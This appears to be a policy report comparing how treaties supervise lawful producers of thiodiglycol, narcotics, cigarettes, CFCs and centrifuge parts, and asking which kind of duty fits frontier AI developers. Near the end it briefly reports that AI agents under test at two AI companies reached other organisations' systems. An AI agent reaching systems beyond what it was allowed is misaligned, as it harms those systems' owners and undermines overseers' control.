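An imaginary company makes about 40 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year and sells most of it to ink manufacturers. Its output is well above both the one-tonne threshold for declaration and the ten-tonne threshold for inspection. The steps below follow the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part VII*, which governs Schedule 2 chemicals.

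In autumn 2025 the company tells its National Authority how much it expects to make in 2026 and when. The government must send this forecast to the OPCW at least 60 days before the new year. If the company later plans an extra production run, the government must declare the run at least five days before it begins.

The government must submit a second declaration, covering the past year, within 90 days after that year ends. By 31 March 2026 the OPCW should have the plant's figures for 2025, including the total amounts of thiodiglycol that the site produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported. The declaration also gives the plant's owner, address, building and production capacity, and what the chemical was for. If the company exported any of it, the government must name the countries that received it.

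The company cannot leave the system by stopping production for a few months. A site remains declarable if it exceeded one tonne in any of the previous three calendar years or expects to do so in the next. The same period applies to the inspection threshold, so inspectors can still visit a plant that has recently cut its output.

A newly declared site above the inspection threshold must receive an initial inspection within a year. The inspectors assess the risk the site poses, considering factors such as the toxicity of its products, the quantities it stores and how easily someone could convert the equipment. They also draft a facility agreement, which the state and the OPCW should conclude within 90 days of the visit. The agreement sets out how often inspections should take place and how inspectors will conduct them. After the initial inspection, the OPCW chooses sites according to risk and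 must keep the exact timing unpredictable. No site may receive more than two routine inspections in a calendar year. The UK government reports that Schedule 2 sites in Britain have received one every three to four years on average.

Suppose the OPCW chooses the thiodiglycol plant in June 2026. In Britain, the National Authority telephones the company as soon as it receives the notice, which may come only 48 hours before the inspectors arrive at the site. Two to four inspectors usually come, and British officials escort them throughout. A company representative first briefs the inspectors for up to three hours, because they know little about the site's manufacturing processes beforehand. The inspectors then look at the thiodiglycol plant and places such as storage areas, laboratories and waste treatment facilities. They may also ask to see the medical room, because its equipment and medicines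 could indicate that people on the site handle something more dangerous than thiodiglycol.

The inspectors have three aims. They check that the site is not making any Schedule 1 chemical, that its figures match its declarations, and that nobody has diverted thiodiglycol to a prohibited use. Part VII provides for sampling to check for undeclared scheduled chemicals, but the British guide describes sampling as only occasional. Most of the evidence on quantities comes from production logs, invoices, delivery notes and stock records, which the inspectors use to calculate a mass balance:

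opening stock + production + purchases = use on site + sales and exports + waste and losses + closing stock

If the company began 2025 with 3 tonnes, made 40 and bought none, it has 43 tonnes to account for. According to its records, it used 12 tonnes on site, sold 20 at home, exported 7 and lost 1 as waste, which should leave 3 tonnes at the end of the year. The stocktake confirms this, so the account balances.

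Suppose the production log shows 46 tonnes instead of the declared 40. The inspectors have to find out where the other six tonnes went. If invoices show that an ink manufacturer bought them, the company has made a false declaration, perhaps through a clerical mistake, but the material is accounted for. The inspectors would probably record an "issue requiring further attention", the OPCW's category for serious omissions and considerably inaccurate figures. The company and the National Authority would then correct and resubmit the declaration. A smaller error, such as an outdated company name, leads only to a note to "gather further information", and the company can usually correct it in its next declaration.

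If the company has no records for the six tonnes, or refuses to let the inspectors see a relevant building, the inspectors may record an "uncertainty". This very rare finding means they could not confirm that the chemical had stayed in lawful use, or that the site was free of Schedule 1 production, and it suggests to the other parties that the state itself is not complying. The company also faces consequences at home. In Britain, it could be prosecuted under the Chemical Weapons Act 1996 for failing to keep adequate records or for obstructing access.

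The inspectors draft their preliminary findings within 24 hours of finishing an inspection, and the company and the National Authority can suggest corrections. The final report usually follows within two weeks. Britain receives about ten inspections a year, and the guide reports that most end without unresolved issues. However, this is the British government's description of its own record, and Britain has an experienced National Authority.

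### Trade secrets and trade restrictions

Inspectors may see trade secrets, so both the treaty and national law limit what they can learn and pass on. Schedule 2 declarations give actual production totals, but declarations for Schedule 3 chemicals and the fourth group give only broad ranges, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes. Other governments can ask the OPCW for a list of declared Schedule 2 sites, including the owner, the address, the plant's main activities and the name of the chemical. They are not entitled to know how much the site made or its production capacity. A foreign government could learn that the company makes thiodiglycol, but would not find out through this route whether it made 11 tonnes or 400.

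During an inspection, the company can use "managed access". According to the UK government, this may mean covering equipment unrelated to the inspection, logging off computers or letting inspectors choose a few documents at random from a larger set. The government's guide advises companies to use managed access sparingly, because routine use would make the inspectors suspicious. A company that uses it must still show that its work is lawful. At the end of the inspection, officials check that inspectors have erased their computers' hard drives and are not taking documents away without permission. Disclosing information obtained under the Chemical Weapons Act without authorisation is a crime, with limited exceptions.

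The convention restricts trade as well as production. States may transfer Schedule 1 chemicals only to other parties and for the four permitted purposes, and in nearly all cases both governments must notify the OPCW at least 30 days in advance. The recipient may not pass the chemicals on to a third country. Since 2000, three years after the convention entered into force, states may trade Schedule 2 chemicals only with other parties. They may allow exports of Schedule 3 chemicals to non-parties, but must require a certificate in which the recipient state names the end users and promises that the chemicals will be used only for permitted purposes and not transferred again.

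For Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals, governments also declare total imports and exports by country, which gives the OPCW a second way to check the figures. If one country declares exporting seven tonnes of thiodiglycol to another, which declares importing only five, the difference has to be explained. The cause may be innocent, such as a shipment that left in December and arrived in January. The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022) includes guidance on resolving these discrepancies.

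### Why chemical companies supported the treaty

Governments negotiated the convention in Geneva during the 1980s and finished it in 1992. They wanted a ban that inspectors could check in commercial plants, but few diplomats knew how these plants worked. Trade associations from the United States, Europe and Japan advised the negotiators, and several governments organised trial inspections at working sites. In September 1989 Australia hosted a conference on chemical weapons in Canberra for officials and company representatives from more than 60 countries, where the industry publicly backed a global ban.

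Companies had several reasons to help. They didn't want the public to associate them with poison gas, especially after Iraq had used chemical weapons made with foreign-supplied materials against Iran. That war had also led exporting countries to tighten controls on precursors, so companies could expect more regulation with or without a treaty. By taking part, they could argue for rules they found acceptable. The production ranges, time limits and managed access in the final text all protect commercial interests, though it is hard to tell how much of this governments would have wanted without the industry's involvement.

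The ban on Schedule 2 trade with non-parties gave companies another reason to want their governments to join. When the United States debated ratification in 1997, the Chemical Manufacturers Association warned that staying out could cost the industry as much as $600 million a year in exports. If the United States had stayed out, an American producer of thiodiglycol would eventually have lost its customers in every member state. Opponents argued that the treaty would burden thousands of American businesses, including many that had nothing to do with weapons, but the Senate approved it that April. The incentive to join is much weaker now because only a handful of countries remain outside the convention.

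The UK government also held what it calls "intensive consultations" with chemical companies before the convention took effect in the UK in April 1997.

### Criminal law alongside inspection

Article VII requires each party to punish private persons who do what the convention prohibits. The OPCW considers seven "initial measures" the minimum for every party, even one with no declarable chemical plants. Its *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) lists them as definitions, controls on toxic chemicals and their transfer, prohibited acts, penalties, coverage of crimes abroad, a legal basis for further regulations, and a National Authority. A country without a chemical industry therefore still needs some supervision of trade as well as a criminal law.

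Criminal law penalizes failure to comply with the National Authority's requests, and it also covers activities below the declaration thresholds. A site that handles 900 kg of thiodiglycol a year does not have to be declared, but its owner would still commit a crime by knowingly selling a single drum for making mustard gas.

Supervision makes some crimes harder to commit. An employee who wanted to divert thiodiglycol from the imaginary plant would have to falsify the production log or hide the loss in the figures for sales and waste. If the chemical went abroad, the export figures might not match the receiving country's import figures. When the authorities suspect diversion, they can start with a declared site and usually a set of records.

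Verification makes diversion riskier but does not rule it out, because inspectors visit only a fraction of sites each year and small users do not appear in the declarations. The OPCW makes a stronger claim in a draft description of its work in 2025, where it states that verification activities "ensure" that nobody diverts scheduled chemicals to illicit uses. Police still have to find a group that buys chemicals in small amounts and works in a rented garage.

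The convention does have a procedure for suspicious sites that nobody has declared. Any party may request a "challenge inspection" of a site in another party's territory, with 12 hours' notice. According to the UK government's guide, no state has ever requested one.

### How well the system works

Many governments miss the deadline for declaring the previous year's activities. OPCW figures show that 90 states with something to declare for 2024 had submitted their declarations by 31 March 2026, but 21 of them, almost a quarter, had missed the deadline a year earlier. Belgium was one day late and Singapore four, while Turkmenistan submitted its declaration in November 2025 and Kuwait nearly a year after the deadline. For 2025, 66 states with declarable activities were on time, down from 69 for 2024.

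A late declaration makes it harder to choose inspection sites using current information, but it does not necessarily mean that anyone is hiding anything. It is potentially more serious when a government has a declarable plant and submits nothing, because that government does not appear in these totals. The OPCW cannot assume that every country that submits nothing is breaking the rules, since many have no plants above the thresholds. Forecasts for Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 sites are more often on time. Of the 37 states with declarable activities that had submitted forecasts for 2026, only two were late, both by a few days.

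The OPCW used to plan 241 industry inspections a year, but it reduced the number during the COVID-19 pandemic and planned 200 in both 2024 and 2025, including 130 at plants in the fourth group. The UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026), delivered that March, still called for a return to 241 and linked the matter to the organisation's resources. Declared sites number in the thousands, so even 241 inspections a year would leave most of them unvisited that year.

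National laws are also incomplete. By 31 July 2025, 130 of the convention's 193 parties had legislation covering all seven initial measures, according to the OPCW. Another 36 had covered some of them, and 27 had either passed no law or not told the OPCW of one. Only nine of those 27 answered the OPCW's request for information in 2025. The figures come from governments' own reports, and some governments have contradicted their earlier answers, partly because of poor record-keeping.

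By contrast, 192 of the 193 parties have set up or designated a National Authority. Setting up an office is much easier than passing a law that gives it power over companies. In a country that has the office but not the law, officials can ask a chemical firm for its production figures but cannot legally compel it to answer.

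## What happens when lawful firms supply illicit trade?

Diversion occurs when lawfully made goods pass into unlawful hands or uses. A thief may break into a warehouse, a buyer may lie about what the goods are for, or a manufacturer may know where they are going and sell them anyway. Goods that were first covered by a duty to supervise industry then become a matter for the police, so the two duties are hardest to separate in cases of diversion. Governments have had to deal with the diversion of morphine, cigarettes, refrigerants and machined aluminium.

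### Medicines under the drug conventions

The Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961 covers morphine, cocaine, heroin and many synthetic opioids. Companies lawfully make some of each, including about 944 kg of heroin in 2023. Article 29 requires every private manufacturer to hold a licence (United Nations, 1961), whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention lets a company make thiodiglycol without one. The manufacturer also needs periodic permits that state which drugs it may make and how much of each. Its government must prevent it from holding more of these drugs than it needs for normal business.

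The convention also caps what each country may make and import. Every year a government estimates how much of each drug its patients and laboratories will consume, how much its factories will turn into other drugs, and what stocks the country should hold in December. It later sends in returns that show what actually happened, every quarter for imports and exports and once a year for most other matters. For each drug, Article 21 sets this limit:

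manufacture + imports ≤ consumption + use in making other drugs + exports + planned additions to stock + special government purposes

Consumption and use in making other drugs count toward a country's limit only up to the government's estimates. Suppose a government estimates that its hospitals will consume 500 kg of morphine and its factories will turn 1,500 kg into codeine. It also plans to add 100 kg to stocks, and its companies export 200 kg. If the estimates prove accurate, the country may make and import 2,300 kg in total. If its returns show that it made and imported 2,350 kg, the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), which monitors the drug treaties, deducts whatever remains of the extra 50 kg from the next year's allowance.

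A company that trades in these drugs across borders needs an import authorisation from the importing country's government and an export authorisation from the exporting country's. Officials in the exporting country must check that the import document is genuine before they release the shipment. Under the United Nations' *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs*, officials must detain any consignment that lacks an export authorisation. Manufacturers, traders and hospitals must also record every acquisition and disposal and keep the records for at least two years. Two companies and two governments therefore have records of a lawful morphine shipment.

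The Board has no right to inspect factories. It can ask a government for an explanation, publish its findings and, in serious cases, recommend that other parties stop trading drugs with that country.

The 1961 convention already required states to punish traffickers, but the 1988 trafficking convention has far more detailed rules on crime (United Nations, 1988). It includes a version of the usual rule that states must surrender or prosecute suspects, and it forbids states to withhold evidence on the grounds of bank secrecy. It also encourages "controlled delivery", in which police let an intercepted shipment continue under surveillance so that they can identify the buyers.

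Article 12 of the 1988 convention covers precursors, the chemicals from which traffickers make drugs. Many of these chemicals have ordinary industrial uses, and their makers face lighter controls than makers of morphine do. Governments may license precursor manufacturers but don't have to. They must monitor international trade in close cooperation with the companies involved, which have to report suspicious orders. An importing country can insist on advance notice of shipments. Article 12 therefore requires governments to supervise lawful companies as part of a treaty against crime, and it enlists those companies to help find the customers whom the rest of the treaty is meant to punish.

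### How much leaks from the lawful drug trade

The Board considers these controls very successful. *International cooperation through the drug control conventions has helped people across the globe* (2026), a UN Information Service press release on the Board's latest annual report, describes diversion of lawfully produced drugs as "very low". Diversion has "virtually stopped" for psychotropic substances, which include sedatives such as diazepam and fall under a separate 1971 convention.

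The history of sedatives is the best evidence for this. The 1971 convention did not require import and export authorisations for the substances in its two least strict schedules, and traffickers diverted them widely from international trade during the 1970s and 1980s. In resolutions of 1985, 1987 and 1993, the UN's Economic and Social Council asked governments to require authorisations for these substances. All the major trading countries now do so. In its report for 2024, the INCB said it knew of only one diversion of psychotropic substances from international trade in recent years. Demand for sedatives may also have shifted to other drugs or to illicit laboratories, so the authorisations may not explain all of the fall in diversion, but the fall was large and followed a specific change in the rules.

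The Board is judging a system that it helps to run, and its data have gaps. By November 2024 it had received annual statistics on narcotic drugs for 2023 from 161 of the 214 countries and territories it had asked, and only 99 had met the deadline. Most of the large producers and consumers reported, but the Board was concerned about the quality of some of their figures. It asked 32 countries about mismatches in their 2023 trade in narcotic drugs, and 21 had replied. The explanations were mostly clerical errors, such as listing a transit country as the buyer. For psychotropic substances, it queried 745 discrepancies in the 2022 data with 114 governments and heard back from 65. The unanswered queries make "virtually stopped" a less certain claim, though they do not show that drugs went missing.

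The Board's strongest claim is also limited to international trade, so it leaves out pharmacies and doctors' surgeries. World production of the painkiller oxycodone rose to a record 138 tons in 2013, while people in North America were dying of overdoses linked to prescription drugs. A manufacturer could have been licensed for all it made, and a country could have stayed within its estimates, because the treaty checks production against the amount a government says it needs. The Board acknowledged in its 2024 report that non-medical demand for synthetic drugs stems partly from the pharmaceutical industry and medical prescriptions.

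Precursor controls can stop individual shipments. In March 2024 governments decided to list 1-boc-4-piperidone, a chemical used to make fentanyl, and the listing took effect that December. Three months later, authorities used the Board's online notification system to stop three tons of it, which could have made between 1.4 and 3.3 tons of fentanyl. *UN drug alert stops shipment that could have made 1.6 billion lethal fentanyl doses* (Mishra, 2026) gives the Board's upper estimate of the potentially lethal doses, which assumes about two milligrams each. Governments used the system to monitor more than 34,000 planned shipments in 2025, according to a copy of the story on Global Issues (2026).

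The notification system worked here because the chemical was already on the list. Illicit chemists can switch to a closely related unlisted compound, and governments then need months to add it. In 2024 governments tried to prevent such switches by listing two whole families of related chemicals, 16 substances in all, that could be used to make amphetamine-type drugs. The Board also runs a voluntary notification system for unlisted chemicals.

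### Illicit production and the shortage of morphine

Critics of the drug treaties look at the whole market, where the results are much worse. *Evidence that cannot be contained* (2025), by IDPC, a group that advocates drug policy reform, cites United Nations estimates that 316 million people used drugs in 2023, up from 243 million in 2013. Population growth accounts for part of the increase.

The growth in drug use is mainly evidence about the suppression duty, which is much harder to fulfil. It does not refute the Board's finding about diversion, because illicit producers seldom need a lawful factory. Licensed companies made 50.7 kg of cocaine in 2023, while the UN Office on Drugs and Crime put illicit output that year at more than 3,700 tons, about 70,000 times as much. Even perfect supervision of the licensed companies would have had no visible effect on the cocaine market. Tight controls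 on lawful drugs may even have encouraged traffickers to make their own, although that is hard to prove from these figures.

The objection about medical supply bears more directly on supervision. The Board considers a country's consumption of opioid painkillers "very inadequate" below 100 standard daily doses per million inhabitants per day. In 2023, consumption averaged 42 in Africa and 43 in South Asia. The world had enough raw material. Companies made 178.8 tons of morphine that year, but patients consumed only about 32.5 tons of it directly as morphine.

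INCB (2026) suggests that some governments underestimate their medical needs. Because the estimate is a legal limit on supply, a low one can leave hospitals without morphine, and patients may never learn why. A government can submit a supplementary estimate at any time to raise the limit. The Board also mentions commercial interests, training and national regulations among the causes of shortages, so better estimates would not be enough where money for medicine is short or doctors are not trained to prescribe it. Still, a supervisory regime that tracks only diversion to illicit trade will miss shortages caused by low estimates.

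### Cigarette makers and smugglers

Cigarettes are lawful almost everywhere, and smugglers profit mainly by avoiding tax. Manufacturers generally pay no excise duty on cigarettes for export, because the importing country is supposed to collect it. If a trader smuggles them back or diverts them on the way, nobody pays the duty. The trader has already paid the manufacturer, which may also gain smokers who could not afford taxed cigarettes. Its incentives therefore differ from those of a chemical company, which has little to gain from a mustard-gas scandal.

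The tobacco-control researchers Luk Joossens and Martin Raw estimated in *How can cigarette smuggling be reduced?* (2000) that about a third of the world's cigarette exports ended up as contraband. Much like the Board, they compared recorded exports with recorded imports. The estimate is rough because trade statistics contain errors and delays, but these could hardly explain so large a gap.

A gap in statistics cannot establish what a company knew, but in Canada prosecutors obtained admissions. High taxes in the early 1990s had created a market for Canadian cigarettes that manufacturers exported to the United States and smugglers brought back. In 2008 Imperial Tobacco Canada and Rothmans, Benson & Hedges pleaded guilty to helping people sell or possess cigarettes without the required tax stamps. The companies agreed to pay more than C$1.1 billion in fines and civil settlements. Both were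 established companies that sold cigarettes lawfully, and they continued to do so.

In 2004, Philip Morris International agreed with the European Community and several member states to pay $1.25 billion over 12 years, without admitting liability. It also agreed to check its customers, mark its products so officials could trace them, and make further payments when authorities seized its genuine cigarettes in large quantities. According to a 2016 European Commission assessment, seizures of the company's genuine cigarettes fell by about 85 per cent between 2006 and 2014. The total illicit market did not shrink in the same way, because smugglers turned to other brands. Supervision and financial penalties seem to have changed one supplier's behaviour without removing the demand that others could meet.

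Governments later included similar duties in the 2012 Protocol to Eliminate Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products, which supplements the World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control (WHO FCTC). According to the European Commission's (2013) summary, anyone who makes, imports or exports tobacco products or manufacturing equipment needs a licence or equivalent approval. The equipment matters because a smuggler who can buy a cigarette machine can make cigarettes without a licensed factory. The duty to license growers, transporters and wholesalers is weaker and depends on national circumstances.

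Companies must also exercise due diligence, which means finding out who their customers are and whether the business makes sense. According to another WHO FCTC document, these duties depend on the licence. A seller has to check that its customer holds a valid one, and a licensed firm must give the authorities specified records on request. Under the protocol, companies must also monitor whether their sales are in proportion to demand in the intended market. If buyers in a small country suddenly order enough cigarettes for a large one, the supplier should question the order before shipping it.

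The protocol requires each state to set up a tracking and tracing system, with a secure mark on every packet that links to information such as the date and place of manufacture. Police who seize a smuggled carton can then find out which factory made it and who first bought it. Governments may not delegate their own tracking duties to the tobacco industry, since the industry's past conduct was one reason for the treaty. The protocol also has suppression provisions on unlawful conduct, seizure, legal assistance and extradition.

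The protocol entered into force in September 2018, and Tobacco Tactics' *Protocol to Eliminate Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products* gives 25 September 2023 as the deadline for tracking cigarettes. The deadline for other tobacco products is 2028. A 2023 progress report by the WHO FCTC found that implementation varied from article to article. The report relies on governments' own accounts, so it measures laws and systems rather than smuggling. There is no comparable before-and-after figure yet for how much the protocol itself has reduced the illicit trade, and one would be hard to produce because taxes, prices and policing change at the same time.

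### The smuggling of CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are chemicals once used in refrigerators, air conditioners, aerosols and insulating foam. They damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited each country's production and consumption of CFCs, and later changes turned these limits into a phase-out. Developed countries had to stop almost all production and imports by the start of 1996, while developing countries had until 2010.

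The two deadlines created an opportunity for smugglers. American drivers still needed CFC-12 for their car air conditioners, but it was heavily taxed and increasingly scarce in the United States. Factories in developing countries could still make it lawfully, and Russian factories kept making it after their deadline. Smugglers bought it cheaply abroad. Some labelled new CFCs as recycled, which importers could still bring in lawfully, and others declared cargo as being in transit to another country and then sold it locally. Estimates of the illegal trade in the mid-1990s ran to around 20,000 tonnes a year, though nobody could measure it directly.

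The protocol already required annual national reports on production, imports and exports, but yearly totals gave customs officers little help in judging a particular cylinder. In 1997 the parties added Article 4B, which requires each of them to license imports and exports of controlled substances, whether new, used, recycled or reclaimed. Including used material addressed the most common form of false labelling, which was to pass off new substances as used. Licences also allow two governments to compare specific shipments, and many governments later joined a voluntary scheme to check with each other before approving a trade.

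Illegal trade in CFCs became less important after licensing began, but it is hard to say how much of this was due to licensing. In the same period, Russia closed its CFC factories (around the end of 2000), developing countries cut production, and old cars were scrapped. Licensing did give customs officers a simple test, because an import without a licence was illegal whatever its label said.

### CFC-11 and the evidence in the air

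By 2010 all countries were supposed to have ended CFC production, except for small exempted uses. The atmospheric concentration of CFC-11, which manufacturers had used to make foam, should have been falling steadily as old foam and equipment released what was left. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018), by a team led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, showed that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012.

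Scientists can infer emissions of CFC-11 from its concentration in the air because they know roughly how fast it breaks down. If the concentration falls more slowly than this rate predicts, more of the gas must be entering the air. The team calculated that emissions had increased by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 per cent, although governments had reported almost no production since 2006. Old buildings might have released more as owners demolished them, and changes in air circulation can also affect the readings. The team thought neither explanation sufficient and concluded that new, unreported production was likely. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened, which pointed to a source in the north, and measurements in Hawaii suggested that the source was in eastern Asia.

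Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan narrowed the search. Their readings spike when the wind comes from a region with new emissions, and weather models can trace the air back to where it came from. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby and colleagues, 2019) used this method and found that emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. The increase came mainly from in and around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei and accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. The rest could have come from elsewhere, because large parts of the world had no stations close enough to detect it.

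The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaigning group, spoke to Chinese foam companies for its 2018 report *Blowing It*, and 18 of them said they used CFC-11, mostly because it was cheaper and worked better. The Chinese government inspected companies, seized illegal material and tightened enforcement, but the production it publicly confirmed was much smaller than atmospheric measurements implied.

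Emissions then fell quickly. A second paper by Montzka and colleagues, *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018–2019* (2021), estimated that they dropped by 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, back to about 52,000 tonnes, which was close to the 2008–2012 average. Separate measurements from the stations in South Korea and Japan indicated that a large part of the fall came from eastern China. The timing suggests that publicity and enforcement worked, but much of the illegally produced CFC-11 is still inside new foam and will escape over the coming decades.

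In the CFC-11 case, lawful foam companies bought a banned ingredient from makers that had declared no production, so the chemical was not simply diverted from a declared supply. A licensing system could not record factories that never applied for a licence. National reports still mattered because scientists used them to work out how much production to expect. If those reports had not shown production near zero, the extra emissions would have been much harder to recognise as a breach.

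### The centrifuge parts from Shah Alam

A.Q. Khan's network used lawful companies as suppliers, some of which did not know what they were making. In 1997 Libya asked Khan for gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that can enrich uranium for power stations or bombs. His associate B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, placed an order with Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), a factory in Shah Alam, Malaysia. The factory had about 30 permanent staff and also made car parts. The Royal Malaysia Police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police* (2004) describes the order in detail.

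Tahir presented the components as parts for the oil and gas industry. He sent the factory a Swiss consultant, Urs Tinner, who chose machines and recommended buying 300 tonnes of aluminium bars and tubes from the Singapore subsidiary of a German company. The aluminium was not on a control list. Tinner took back his drawings after the staff finished each component and told them he was protecting trade secrets. He left in October 2003 and took his computer's hard disk.

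SCOPE sent the parts to Dubai in four shipments between December 2002 and August 2003. The order was worth about 13 million ringgit, and the factory's documents listed Dubai as the destination. Tahir then arranged for the parts to travel to Libya on a German-owned ship, the BBC China. In October 2003 authorities examined the ship in the Italian port of Taranto and found five containers holding boxes with SCOPE's name on them. The police list totals more than 25,000 pieces.

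Intelligence work uncovered the shipment. SCOPE's delivery notes and order records became useful only after American and British officers took the matter to the Malaysian police that November, when the police used them to trace the parts as far as Dubai. The search of the ship was also incomplete. Tahir claimed that castings and a dynamo from a Turkish supplier were on the same vessel and reached Libya.

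The police concluded that SCOPE's managers had been deceived and had broken no law. Malaysia's atomic energy act did not control such components, and the country had not signed the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which widens what a state must declare to the agency. Malaysian nuclear experts who saw photographs of the parts could not say for certain that they were centrifuge components.

One reason for caution about this account is that the government had an interest in the outcome. Dawn's *Malaysia to investigate N-related supply* reports that the prime minister's son was the largest shareholder in SCOPE's parent company. The police report also gives the number of component types as 14 in one place and 12 in another. The police stressed that the parts had many uses, but their list included casings and molecular pumps, which the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines covered when they were specially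 prepared for gas centrifuges. Malaysia was not a member of the group. Even so, the claim that ordinary machinists did not recognise the parts is believable, because Tahir and Tinner had good reason to hide from them what the parts were for.

The main treaty-like response was paragraph 3 of Resolution 1540, which requires states to control exports, brokering and transit. Malaysia signed the Additional Protocol in 2005 and passed a Strategic Trade Act in 2010. The act requires permits for listed goods and can also cover unlisted goods if the exporter knows or suspects that they are for a weapons programme. It would not necessarily have stopped the order placed with SCOPE, because an honest factory may suspect nothing if its customer lies convincingly, but it would have given officials a legal reason to ask about the order.

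Criminal law had modest results against the people who organised the trade. Pakistan pardoned Khan after he confessed. Malaysia held Tahir without trial under a security law from 2004 to 2008. Courts in Germany and Switzerland eventually convicted several European members of the network, including Tinner, but their sentences were short for people who had helped supply a nuclear weapons programme. The Taipei Times (2008) reports that SCOPE later closed, although the Malaysian investigation had cleared it.

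### When a supplier becomes an offender

Records exposed diversion when the goods had been lawfully recorded and someone compared one set of records with another. A shipment of sedatives needs matching documents in two countries, and comparing cigarette exports with imports revealed a vast illegal trade long before any company pleaded guilty. SCOPE also kept records, but no official had a duty to examine them until foreign intelligence officers explained what the parts were for. The makers of new CFC-11 kept their production out of the official figures, so scientists had to detect it from measurements of the atmosphere.

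Supervision is most useful against leaks from known producers. Hidden producers may be found only through police work, intelligence or physical traces such as gases. Criminal law is then necessary, because the threat of losing a licence does not deter someone who hides a factory or falsifies a customs form without ever having held one.

A lawful supplier usually becomes an offender by knowingly helping illicit trade. Under the 1988 drug convention, a company that sells a listed precursor must report suspicious orders, and it commits a crime if it supplies the chemical knowing that the buyer will make illicit drugs. According to the police, SCOPE made parts for a secret nuclear programme but remained a lawful firm because Tahir had deceived it. The Canadian tobacco companies sold a legal product but became offenders because they helped smugglers sell it.

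Proving what a company knew is difficult, because a profitable customer gives it a reason not to ask questions. Due diligence requirements make it harder for the company to claim ignorance. If a cigarette maker must compare its sales with demand in the destination country, its records will show when an order was too large, and a prosecutor can ask why it shipped the goods anyway. If it never made the comparison, it has broken the conditions of its licence, even if nobody can prove that it knew about the smuggling.

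Regulators may still have to supervise a firm after it is convicted. Imperial Tobacco Canada kept selling cigarettes after its guilty plea, so officials had to keep checking its taxes and shipments, with more reason to be suspicious.

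## Which kind of duty fits frontier AI developers?

The leading frontier AI developers are known companies that sell lawful products, so they resemble the thiodiglycol manufacturer much more than the cigarette smuggler. A supervisory duty currently fits them best, though less well than it fits chemical manufacturers. Governments have not agreed on what safe AI development requires, and a person who misuses a model may never deal with the company that trained it.

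### How the leading developers compare

No major jurisdiction bans the training or sale of general-purpose AI models as such, and the frontier companies are few and easy to find. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects international rules to focus on five to ten of the world's biggest companies. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three producers worldwide, whereas each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists has between 6 and 59. Large training sites are also much harder to hide from officials than a rented garage where someone is making mustard gas. Belfield estimates that the biggest training run possible by 2030 would need a data centre drawing five gigawatts, about as much as a city of a million people.

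These figures are based on the assumption that progress will keep requiring more and more computing power. Belfield accepts that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, would weaken the case for rules that rely on computing power.

Frontier AI developers, like chemical firms, have real but only partial incentives to cooperate. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of AI capabilities, and leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Anthropic has also given members of Congress a draft law, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises. Under the draft, outside evaluators would regularly review the largest developers, and the government could block a model only by persuading a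 federal judge that the model posed a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The bill would also override some state laws. Chemical companies likewise helped to write the rules that would bind them, and got limits on intrusion in return.

But competition gives developers a reason to weaken their safety commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its earlier commitment to pause development if it could not show that its safety measures were adequate. Sofi (2026) reports in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* that the company said such promises do not work when competitors make no equivalent ones. A rule that binds every developer would ease that problem, so the episode is a better argument for regulation than for trusting the firms.

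The supervisory model fits developers least well in how supervisors would get information and measure success. Sofi points out that the OPCW has chemical weapons expertise but cannot compel an AI company to share its tests of whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent. Even if it could, the results would be harder to judge than a chemical plant's mass balance. Inspectors can check whether 43 tonnes are accounted for, but developers often learn what a model can do only after training it.

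Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* (2026) recounts how, during 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were testing AI agents (software that carries out tasks without step-by-step human direction) when the agents reached other organisations' systems. Nothing in the account suggests either company intended this. Lawful firms can therefore cause harm without criminal intent, and a duty that only punishes wrongdoers would do little to prevent such harm.

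### Does any government license training?

A developer that has to send a notice, register or pay for an audit can still go ahead without an official's approval, which a licence would require. None of the five jurisdictions below requires a licence to train a frontier model. The thresholds are based on the number of arithmetic operations used in training, a rough measure of a model's scale.

| | Who is covered | Before training | At release | Afterwards |
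|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Models above 10²⁵ operations, presumed to pose "systemic risk" | Notice to the European Commission, due within two weeks of learning that a model has reached or will reach the threshold | Technical documentation; risk assessment | Incident reports; the Commission can demand information and restrict a model |
| California | Models above 10²⁶ operations; extra duties for developers with over $500 million in revenue | Nothing | Public report on the model | Published safety framework; incident reports within 15 days |
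| New York, from 2027 | As in California | Disclosure statement from large developers | As in California | Published safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois, from 2027 | As in California | As in New York | As in California | Incident reports within 72 hours; safety framework and yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| China | Generative AI services offered to the public | Nothing | Security assessment and filing, if the service could sway public opinion | Supervision by the internet regulator |

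New York comes closest to licensing training. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, a large developer must have a current disclosure statement on file to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state. The statement identifies the company, its offices, its contacts and, if it is privately held, everyone who owns at least 5 per cent. The company must renew it every two years and pay a share of the regulator's costs. But the statement doesn't cover whether the developer's next model is safe, and the text has no step at which officials approve or reject the plan. The developer is in much the same position as the thiodiglycol plant, which must be declared but doesn't need approval to operate.

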